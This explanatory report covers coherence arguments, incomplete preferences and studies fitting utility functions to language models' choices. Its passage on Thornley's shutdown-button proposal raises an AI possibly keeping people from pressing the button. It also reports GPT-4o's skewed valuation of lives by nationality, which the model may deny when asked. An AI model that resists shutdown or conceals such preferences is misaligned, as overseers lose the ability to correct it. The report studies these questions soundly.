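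Wald's theorem comes closest to the first premise, but it assumes completeness, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Shah agreed with Thornley about what the theorems say, but thought other writers had only left out some of the conditions, as people do when they describe mathematics in English. The omission matters here because there is no obvious reason for every capable agent to have complete preferences.

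### The pump against incomplete preferences

Suppose a program manages a clinic's supplies. Option A is a vaccine fridge, A-minus is the same fridge with a shelf missing, and B is a month of an interpreter's time. The program prefers A to A-minus but cannot compare either with B.

This differs from indifference. If the program were indifferent between the fridge and the interpreter, adding £10 to the fridge would make it prefer the fridge. If it still has no preference after the £10 is added, it has a *preferential gap*. Its choice between the two doesn't show which attitude it has, because a program that has to choose may pick arbitrarily in either case.

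The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such agents in 1997. The program starts with A. Someone offers B for it, and since the program doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. Someone then offers A-minus for B. The program doesn't prefer B to A-minus either, so it may accept again and end up with a worse fridge than it started with.

The program can refuse either offer, unlike the diner, whose preferences require every swap. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by never letting the agent take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The table shows how the program handles the two offers.

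| Offer | What its preferences allow | What they allow with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| B in exchange for A | Keep A or take B | Keep A or take B |
| A-minus in exchange for B | Keep B or take A-minus | Keep B |

When the program takes B, the interpreter, it turns down A. Because A-minus is worse than A, the rule forbids switching to A-minus, so the program keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

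The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made an agent choose something it liked less. Thornley shows that this cannot happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A and then has to choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A, but the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Since both options are worse than A, the agent would have kept A if it had foreseen this choice.

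Yudkowsky replied that an agent that can't compare two goods shouldn't object to swapping one for the other, so he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses the one swap he needs.

The best defense of the money-pump argument is that the rule makes an agent's choice depend on options it no longer has. Two programs could both hold the interpreter contract and face the same offer of A-minus, yet one would have to refuse because it once held a better fridge. Anyone who thinks a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead will find this arbitrary. But Thornley's agent uses its history only when its preferences don't settle the choice. And even if philosophers judged the rule irrational, engineers could still build a capable system that followed it.

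Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of using money pumps to justify the axioms. Gustafsson argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable machines will be like. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can resist those too.

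Bales also objects that the continuity pump doesn't produce a guaranteed loss. The clinic that won't accept any risk of a fatal crash for the sake of more deliveries will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of a crash, and the same to remove a 0.1% or 0.001% risk. This may look excessive, but the clinic gets something it cares about for the penny. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that every capable AI would avoid it. He concludes that nobody has justified the first premise for all four axioms, although he suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how a system behaves.

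### Whether closing the gaps pays

An agent can also do worse than it needs to by refusing too many trades. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once saw nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or anchovy. He later changed his mind, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent can better satisfy its original preferences by committing to more complete ones.

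In their example, the agent is a committee of two, John and David, either of whom can veto a swap of pizza toppings. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They agree only that pepperoni is better than mushroom, so the committee cannot compare anchovy with either.

Suppose the committee starts with mushroom on half of evenings and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half it starts with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. It has four possible plans, since it can either swap or not in each case.

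| Plan | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Ranking that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Accept both swaps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Swap only mushroom for anchovy | 0 | 1 | 0 | David's |
| Swap only anchovy for pepperoni | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | John's |

If both members use their vetoes, the committee refuses both swaps. John and David would each be better off accepting both, which replaces a 50% chance of mushroom with a 50% chance of pepperoni, so they have a reason to agree in advance to waive their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell let the members waive them with chosen probabilities, so that the deal can still benefit both when the offers are less evenly balanced. Refusing both swaps is also the only plan that fits no complete ranking. It would imply that mushroom is at least as good as anchovy and anchovy at least as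 good as pepperoni, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Thornley answered that the loss comes from a short-sighted veto rule, which an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to use. If the agent can see the whole sequence of offers, it can choose the better plan without changing its preferences. Otherwise, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

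A designer with more foresight could still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley argued that this helps only when some offers are more likely than others. Suppose half the time, choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and the other half of the time, choosing B means missing an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever value of *p* the designer sets.

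### Petersen's theorems and Wentworth's reply

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) works out formally which sure losses and missed sure gains an agent with preferential gaps can avoid. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic*, a stricter standard, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. The supplies program without Thornley's rule can be unexploitable but isn't opportunistic.

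Petersen's rule for such agents is Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans its current preferences make acceptable. It picks any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. When the supplies program holds B, keeping B and taking A-minus are both acceptable, but taking A-minus was already worse at the start than keeping A. The committee could likewise follow any of its plans except refusing both swaps.

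He proved that an agent following this rule is opportunistic if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. When the agent knows what each choice leads to, it only needs to look ahead and follow the best plan it sees, reconsidering as it goes. The same method works under uncertainty as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Without that condition, the agent has to reason backwards from its later choices. So incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, even when outcomes are uncertain.

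The rule might also gradually complete the agent's preferences, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. After turning down the good fridge, the supplies program reliably chooses the interpreter over the worse fridge, as if it preferred the interpreter. Petersen argues, however, that choosing an option doesn't show that the agent had to choose it. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule could equally have set off towards the water.

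That reply covers agents that know their options in advance. For agents that discover new choices as they go, Petersen proved limits on trammelling. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If they lead to new outcomes, some gaps may close, but never all of them. If the agent can rank options within groups, such as fridges and interpreters, but not across them, its choice between the best options from each group stays arbitrary.

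Wentworth was not convinced. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling all happens at once. The pizza table partly supports him, because each plan the rule allows fits a complete ranking. It also supports Petersen, because three different rankings remain possible and the committee's preferences don't determine which one it will follow. An observer who has seen the committee's plan can use a utility function to predict its next swap, but could not have predicted the plan from the fact that the committee wastes nothing.

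The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that people can switch off. The system would have a gap between futures in which someone presses the shutdown button and futures in which nobody does, so a small gain from staying on would not give it a reason to interfere with the button. Wentworth worries that the system would first choose one kind of future and then actively keep people from changing it, though he says he may be missing something about the proposal. Petersen's theorems show that such a system could avoid wasting resources, but not that it would leave the button alone.

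### How much pressure towards coherence remains

These objections refute the claim that a capable agent must have a utility function. The money pump argument against cyclic preferences is persuasive if the agent cares about what it loses and keeps meeting the offers. But the argument against incomplete preferences fails if the agent takes account of what it has already turned down, so an agent can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences. An agent whose preferences over some outcomes are incomplete has no utility function over those outcomes.

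Yudkowsky also makes a more cautious claim about how a powerful AI would look to people. He says perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but if the AI's remaining mistakes are too subtle for people to see, it makes sense for them to treat it as if it had coherent preferences. This is reasonable as a first guess about a system that nobody understands. But an agent that follows Petersen's rule would also make no visible mistakes, so failing to catch a system wasting resources is not evidence that its preferences are complete.

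A weaker claim is that agents tend to become more coherent over time. AI Impacts lists the conditions that must hold before the risk of loss will change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to deserve its attention. It must also respond to them by wanting to be consistent. The diner might instead decide that losing a penny is fine, because each of the three swaps that led to the loss was an improvement. Finally, the agent must be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that agents generally have an incentive to become coherent, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

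Developers can use training to correct inconsistencies that an agent cannot detect or correct itself. If a training process scores a purchasing system on what it has left at the end of the month, it will tend to weaken habits of trading in circles at a loss. It is less likely to remove a gap in the system's preferences that causes no losses in the situations it covers. The effect of training therefore depends on which losses it measures and how often they occur, which the theorems do not address.

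Grace expects agents that become more coherent to resemble their earlier selves, with less internal conflict. In her example, a creature has no settled view on whether to trade ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a limit of about twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. She argues that it would also pursue its goals more forcefully because it would stop undoing its own work, much as a company gets further with one chief executive than with three who take turns reversing one another's policies. This seems plausible for systems that begin with ordinary aims such as money or completed tasks. If she is right, people will learn more about what a system will do from its starting aims than from its having become consistent in pursuing them.

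## What tests show about the preferences of language models

The arguments so far don't establish what preferences actual AI systems have. Researchers have begun to look for preferences in large language models, which are programs that learn from a vast amount of human writing to produce text. Nobody writes a utility function into such a model, so researchers offer it pairs of outcomes, record which it picks, and check whether some utility function fits the answers. A good fit shows that the model's choices match a utility function, but not that the model computes one.

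### From answers to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth.

1. They show a language model two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with one letter only.
2. They repeat the question, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the outcomes. Answers can vary because the model picks its words partly at random.
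3. They fit a utility function to the frequencies of the answers.
4. They use the fitted function to predict the answers to pairs they held out of the fitting.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so the researchers ask about only some of them. They favour pairs whose outcomes seem close in utility and pairs that include outcomes they have rarely asked about.

An ordinary utility function would predict the same answer every time. The researchers instead use a *random utility model*, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance of picking *x* over *y* then depends on the averages and variances of both:

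$$\Pr(\text{pick } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a kayak averages 1 and a horse 0, each with variance 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the language model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. If the kayak averages 0.25 instead, the share falls to about 60%.

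The distance between two outcomes on this scale depends on how often the model's choice between them flips. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived distances from the gambles an agent accepts, and the two scales can differ. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes.

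### What changed as models grew

Mazeika and colleagues report in their main text that they tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, though an appendix lists 33 models. They found that several measures of coherence rose together as the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, increased.

More capable models picked the same outcome more consistently across repetitions and orderings. Mazeika and colleagues treat this decisiveness as a sign of emerging completeness, but they caution that it doesn't by itself show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". A model could give the same answers every time even if those answers fit no ranking.

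"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) also estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, and the largest models' answers did so less than 1% of the time. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out answers more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

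Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about saving different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve for each country and used the curves to work out how many lives in one country scored the same as a given number in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

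### What a forced choice hides

High accuracy on held-out pairs means that a single ranking, with some noise, accounts for most of the answers. It does not show that the model had a preference about every pair, because the prompt required it to choose one option from each.

The supplies program described earlier could not compare a vaccine fridge with an interpreter's time. It might still prefer better fridges to worse ones and longer interpreter contracts to shorter ones, and always name the fridge when forced to choose between the two. A utility function that ranks every fridge above every contract would then predict all its answers. Accuracy on held-out choices would be 100%, so the test would not reveal that the program cannot compare fridges with contracts.

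Language models show signs of having no preference between some outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and count such cases as an even split between the two options. With this method, the fitted utilities predicted held-out answers markedly better across many models.

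The improvement is good evidence that a model has no preference either way when it gives the same letter in both orders. It does not show whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap, since either would count as an even split. Raising the $3,000 slightly would help tell them apart, as adding £10 to the fridge would for the supplies program. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500 and $4,000, that would suggest a gap.

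Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, let models answer "Indifferent" to some questions. This is an improvement, but models still had no way to report that they could not compare the options. One transcript also raises doubt about what the answers mean. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to choose between $20 and $30. Its written reasoning included the point that an AI cannot receive money, went back and forth on what the user expected, and ended with "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30. A single transcript proves little, but a researcher who recorded only the final answer would have counted it as a clear preference for more money.

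### Sensitivity to wording, order and extra options

If a small change in the question changed the ranking, there would be little reason to attribute the ranking to the model. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini for this. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, changed the option labels, and put the question after long extracts from software work. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one phrasing, although a high correlation over many outcomes can hide changes in the order of outcomes with similar utilities.

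Changing the character a model plays has a much larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians and fitted a ranking for each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Tak and colleagues found that models told to feel mild fear never chose to gamble. So a fitted ranking describes a model together with its instructions. Without an assigned role, a model may give the ranking of the assistant its developers trained it to play.

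Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had the model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven open models, they could read the probability of each letter directly. For the five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they relied mostly on repeated answers.

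| Test | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model's preference passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If it favours *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, it favours *a* over *c* | 0.857 to 1.000 |
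| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Two of these names are misleading for readers who know von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. "Completeness" here measures whether the model follows the answer format, so a model with gaps in its preferences could score 1. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" concerns the number of options offered, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which Allais's choices violate, concerns mixing gambles.

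The transitivity scores convert directly into violation rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku violated transitivity in 14.3% of cases and Qwen 3 (8B) in 4.3%, while four models never did. The last two rows instead measure the size of a distortion. The score of Google's Gemma 4, 0.122, corresponds to a useless third option shifting the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. The best score, 0.920, corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

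The reflexivity results fit the explanation that Mazeika and colleagues gave for fixed letters. A model has no reason to prefer one of two identical portfolios, and GPT-4o, which scored 0.009, nearly always gave the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical. Most of their other scores correct for position by asking each question in both orders, but a user who asks once gets the uncorrected answer. When two options are close, their order may decide which one the model picks.

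Every model was averse to risk, to differing degrees. Buchanan and Foster scored a portfolio as *μ* − *βR*, where *μ* is the expected return in per cent, *R* is *μ*² plus the square of the standard deviation, and a larger *β* means greater risk aversion. Their estimates of *β* ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. A portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% has an *R* of 125, and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35% has an *R* of 1,369. The riskier portfolio therefore scores higher only if *β* is below 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. By these estimates, GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, would favour the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o, at 0.007, the safer one.

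Training can change these attitudes. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B), an open model from Meta, towards a *β* of 0.0045 and measured a *β* of 0.00456 on portfolios not used in training. The training raised the model's reflexivity score from 0.836 to 0.987, but its score for ignoring irrelevant options fell from 0.920 to 0.800.

Reasoning before answering also seems to matter. Tak and colleagues found that models complied more with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms when they wrote out their reasoning first, and concluded that models often fail basic requirements of rationality without this step. Buchanan and Foster found high transitivity in models that did not reason first, but they used a different kind of test. Their models chose between portfolios by comparing two pairs of numbers, while some of the questions from Tak and colleagues left the goal open to interpretation.

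Reasoning before answering may also change a model's preferences. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B took a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value, so it was nearly risk-neutral. Larger Qwen models in Buchanan and Foster's test answered without reasoning first and were risk-averse. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's immediate answer may be a poor guide to what it would choose after reasoning.

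### Whether a preferred outcome works as an incentive

People usually make some effort to bring about outcomes they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first fitted a ranking for each model in four domains. The first three were about saving different numbers of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species. The fourth was about political policies. They held out 5% of the pairs in each domain, and the fitted utilities predicted the models' answers to those pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The lowest accuracy for any model in any domain was 0.889.

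Part of this accuracy probably comes from easy pairs. In the first three domains, the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer, so questions that set 1,000 people against one tested very little. The policies in the fourth domain had no such numbers, and accuracy there averaged 0.921, the lowest of the four but still far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in that outcome. One used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged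 which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

The judges declared a tie in just over half of the 8,400 comparisons. If the rankings worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should have won most of the rest. It won 51.2% of them, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This result might mean that the judges could not tell good work from bad, or that the models had no room to improve, so Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt.

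| First text against second text | Share won by the first, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| High-ranked outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
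| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The plea for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The second row used the prompt that the plea had improved on, which promised to fund care at a children's hospital. A high-ranked outcome did no better than that prompt. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably raise the win rate of the preferred one. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on and again found no effect.

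The prompts also told the models not to mention the prize and to focus only on the task, which might have led them to disregard it. The last row of the table counts against this, because a harmful prize made the writing worse. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and that training might make them react to harmful words whether or not they treat the prize as real. So the models might still have treated the sponsor as fictional. The original questions about kayaks and asteroids were just as hypothetical, however, so anyone who dismisses this result for that reason should also doubt that the fitted rankings reveal what a model cares about.

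### Choosing an outcome and working towards it

The rankings predict some behaviour beyond the paired choices used to produce them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also describe experiments by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task.

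Some evidence also suggests that the ranking exists inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical predictors on a model's internal activity as it read about an outcome. In larger models, these predicted the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the information is available inside the model, but it doesn't establish that the model uses it, especially in tasks that don't involve choosing between outcomes.

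On this evidence, language models act on their ranking of outcomes when they choose between outcomes or give advice about such a choice. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments count against the stronger claim that models put effort into bringing about the outcomes they rank highly. The experiments used writing tasks and left out the most capable models because of the cost, so results could differ for longer tasks or stronger models.

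If the clinic asked a language model to choose among the three plans for its van, the model's ranking would affect which patients got their medicines. The order in which someone listed the plans might also affect this. The clinic would have reason to test the ranking before relying on it, even if the model would never work harder to get its preferred plan carried out.

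## Whether outcomes on a single scale settle what is best

A utility function scores every option on one scale, so of any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. Using these scores to find the best act assumes that options can always be ranked this way and that the best act is the one with the best outcome. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Some options seem incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good, and some acts seem wrong even when every alternative would turn out worse.

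### Sartre's student

The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer without him, as Wang (2025) imagines in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, he might still find neither option better.

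The options might be equal. Philosophers check for this with the *small-improvement test*. Suppose the Free French offer the student a post where he would be slightly more useful.

1. Fighting is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Fighting in the new post is better than fighting in the old one.
3. Fighting in the new post is still not better than staying.
4. If fighting and staying were equally good, the new post would be better than staying, which contradicts step 3.
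5. So fighting is not better than staying, worse than staying, or equally good.

The supplies program that couldn't compare a fridge with an interpreter's time passed the same test when £10 made no difference to its preferences. But that case concerned only what the program preferred, whereas Sartre's student wants to know which option *is* better, and he could be wrong about that.

### Ignorance or parity

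On one view, the student merely doesn't know which option is better. Someone who lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier still can't tell after adding a sock to one, yet each suitcase has an exact weight. Steps 1 and 3 might likewise reflect only what the student can detect. Wang says that most philosophers in the field reject this view.

Ruth Chang, who devised the pump against incomplete preferences, replies with cases where the chooser has nothing left to find out. In *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017), a diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to the diner at that moment. Neither tastes better, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight to notice, the cook can add more cream and some cinnamon. Chang makes the same argument about choosing between a week of severe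 pain and a year of moderate headaches.

She argues that knowledge is too high a standard for choices about careers or wars, where people have less authority over the answer. A person can be sure enough that they switched off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. In the same way, people can be sure enough that neither of two careers is better and that the two aren't equally good, although they need more confidence when more is at stake.

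The dessert example is persuasive if there is no fact about taste beyond what the diner can judge. But while adding more cream makes it certain that the pie has improved, the diner could still be wrong in comparing pie with sorbet, which are much less alike than two slices of pie. So the small-improvement test rules out equality only for someone who already trusts the judgements in steps 1 and 3.

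Those who trust them still disagree about how the options are related. Some philosophers think it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that tossing a coin would then always be a reasonable way to decide, which understates how hard these choices are. Others think the options are incomparable. Chang answers that people choose careers and homes for reasons, and sometimes rightly conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if there were no rational basis for comparing them.

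Joseph Raz, who believes that some options are incomparable, argues that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over a banana even when the two are incomparable. Chang replies that if the desire was relevant to the choice, the original comparison should already have included it, and if it wasn't, bringing it in makes this a different choice.

Her own view is that such options are *on a par*. Two things can differ in value by some amount without the difference favouring either.

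| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Sorbet and pie give very different kinds of pleasure, so the difference between them isn't zero. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, but an ordinary bowl and an ordinary slice are close enough in value that neither is better. Chang would not call them incommensurable in this report's sense, because she uses that word for things that share no unit of measurement. One such thing can still be clearly better than another, as a lifetime's achievement is better than a slice of pie.

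Completeness fails whether the options are incomparable or on a par, so the distinction matters little to someone trying to build a utility function. This failure also limits what a machine can learn from watching people. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that Alice picks pie over sorbet. Under the standard theory, we can infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty and predict that she will take pie with cream over sorbet. If the desserts are on a par, neither conclusion follows. This is a problem for Russell's proposal that machines learn people's objectives from their behaviour.

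### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Programs that pursue several objectives often combine them in a *weighted sum*, which multiplies the score on each objective by a weight and adds the results. Planning software in a self-driving car does this with safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible moral judgement about how to distribute risk.

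The other method finds the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used it to study how donated livers are allocated in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but it increases transport time and cost. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, compared them on measures such as total deaths and regional differences in access, and identified those that another policy beat. They left policy makers to choose among the rest.

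For the clinic's van, suppose the two objectives are the expected number of deliveries and the number of urgent ones. Plan A scores 40 and 5, plan B 42 and 0, and plan C 30 and 30. All three are on the front, because none is at least as good as another on both objectives. A weighted sum picks plan B if an urgent delivery counts for less than 1.4 ordinary ones, and plan C if it counts for more. At exactly 1.4, all three plans tie.

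The methods can also disagree. If plan A made only 39 deliveries, 5 of them urgent, it would stay on the front but lose under every weight, because plan B would beat it at any weight below 1.6 and plan C at any weight above 1.36.

Wang argues that neither method can distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, and calls this the *Identification Problem*. A weighted sum gives each option a number, and two numbers can only be equal or unequal. The Pareto front groups together options that are related in different ways. If the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both options are on the front, because preventing the Holocaust means going without the cake. A bundle of three apples and four oranges is on the front with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

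Measuring how evenly a system divides its choices doesn't help either. An even split can result from equality, incommensurability or plain uncertainty.

Wang concludes that every AI agent designed as an optimiser has this problem. The argument establishes a limit on these two methods, but not on computation in general. A program can store an incomplete set of preferences and use Petersen's rule to act on them without wasting anything.

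Language models are harder to classify. Wang thinks a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of a decision-maker, since it has no holiday of its own to plan. It could learn to label choices as hard, but the data for this are scarce. A record that someone chose Lisbon doesn't show whether they preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after thinking it over. Wang adds that behaviour alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. That seems too strong, because repeated choices with small improvements can rule out equality, though the suitcase example shows that they can't rule out uncertainty.

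A program that doesn't account for incommensurability may misrepresent the people it works for. Suppose everyone at the clinic agrees that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact weighting is correct. Any single weight built into the program would then express a view that none of them holds. Wang acknowledges that older software had the same limitation and that people seemed happy with it, but expects the problem to become more noticeable as AI systems take on more general work with less supervision.

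### Several scoring functions in place of one

Wang's proposed remedy starts from a suggestion by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person facing such a choice to a jury whose members each have their own ranking. Wang would give a program several scoring functions with slightly different weights, called an *ensemble*. The program prefers one option to another only if every function scores it higher. If every function scores the two equally, the program is indifferent, and if the functions rank them differently, the choice may be hard.

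Wang gives no numbers, but we can use those from the example of the clinic's van. Suppose plan B's road has closed, leaving plans A and C. The manager thinks an urgent delivery is worth between 1.3 and 1.5 ordinary ones, and that no figure in this range is the correct one. Her program uses three scoring functions.

| Weight of an urgent delivery | Plan A | Plan A plus 1 ordinary delivery | Plan A plus 3 ordinary deliveries | Plan C |
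|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 39 |
| 1.4 | 42 | 43 | 45 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 45 |

The function with a weight of 1.3 scores plan A higher, the one with 1.5 scores plan C higher, and the one with 1.4 scores them equally. Adding one ordinary delivery to plan A breaks the tie, but the function with a weight of 1.5 still scores plan C higher. Because the functions still disagree after this small improvement, the program marks the choice as hard. With three more deliveries, every function scores plan A higher. A program that used only the weight of 1.4 would have scored the original plans equally and switched to plan A after one delivery was added.

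The manager still has to decide where the range ends. If the highest weight were 1.43, one extra delivery would make plan A the unanimous choice, by 43.15 to 42.9. She has therefore replaced one exact number with two, the ends of the range. This is still an improvement, because a small mistake in either one affects only the closest cases.

The method also rarely ranks two different plans as equal, because any differences between them must cancel out under every weighting in the ensemble. Plans A and C contain different numbers of urgent deliveries, so they can tie under one weight but not under all three.

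A more basic difficulty is that a manager who believes there is a single correct weight, but doesn't know it, could use the same three functions. Wang contrasts the ensemble with *robust optimisation*, which assumes that a correct weight exists and usually considers a continuous range of candidates. The manager's assumption about whether a correct weight exists affects what she should do next, but can't be inferred from the scores alone. If she is merely uncertain about the weight, she can gather evidence about patients' needs, or give each weight a probability and average the scores. If no weight is correct, she has nothing to estimate by either method.

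### Handing hard choices to people

Chang would have the program refer options that are on a par to a person. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes to build systems that recognise such options. In hiring, the system would apply the employer's criteria until it reached two candidates that the criteria couldn't rank. It would then pass the case to the hiring committee to clarify which values mattered most. The committee's answer would settle the case and change how the algorithm worked in future.

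The team is also prototyping an app that uses language models to take people through their own hard choices. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show whether the idea works in principle but not how well it would work for a large employer.

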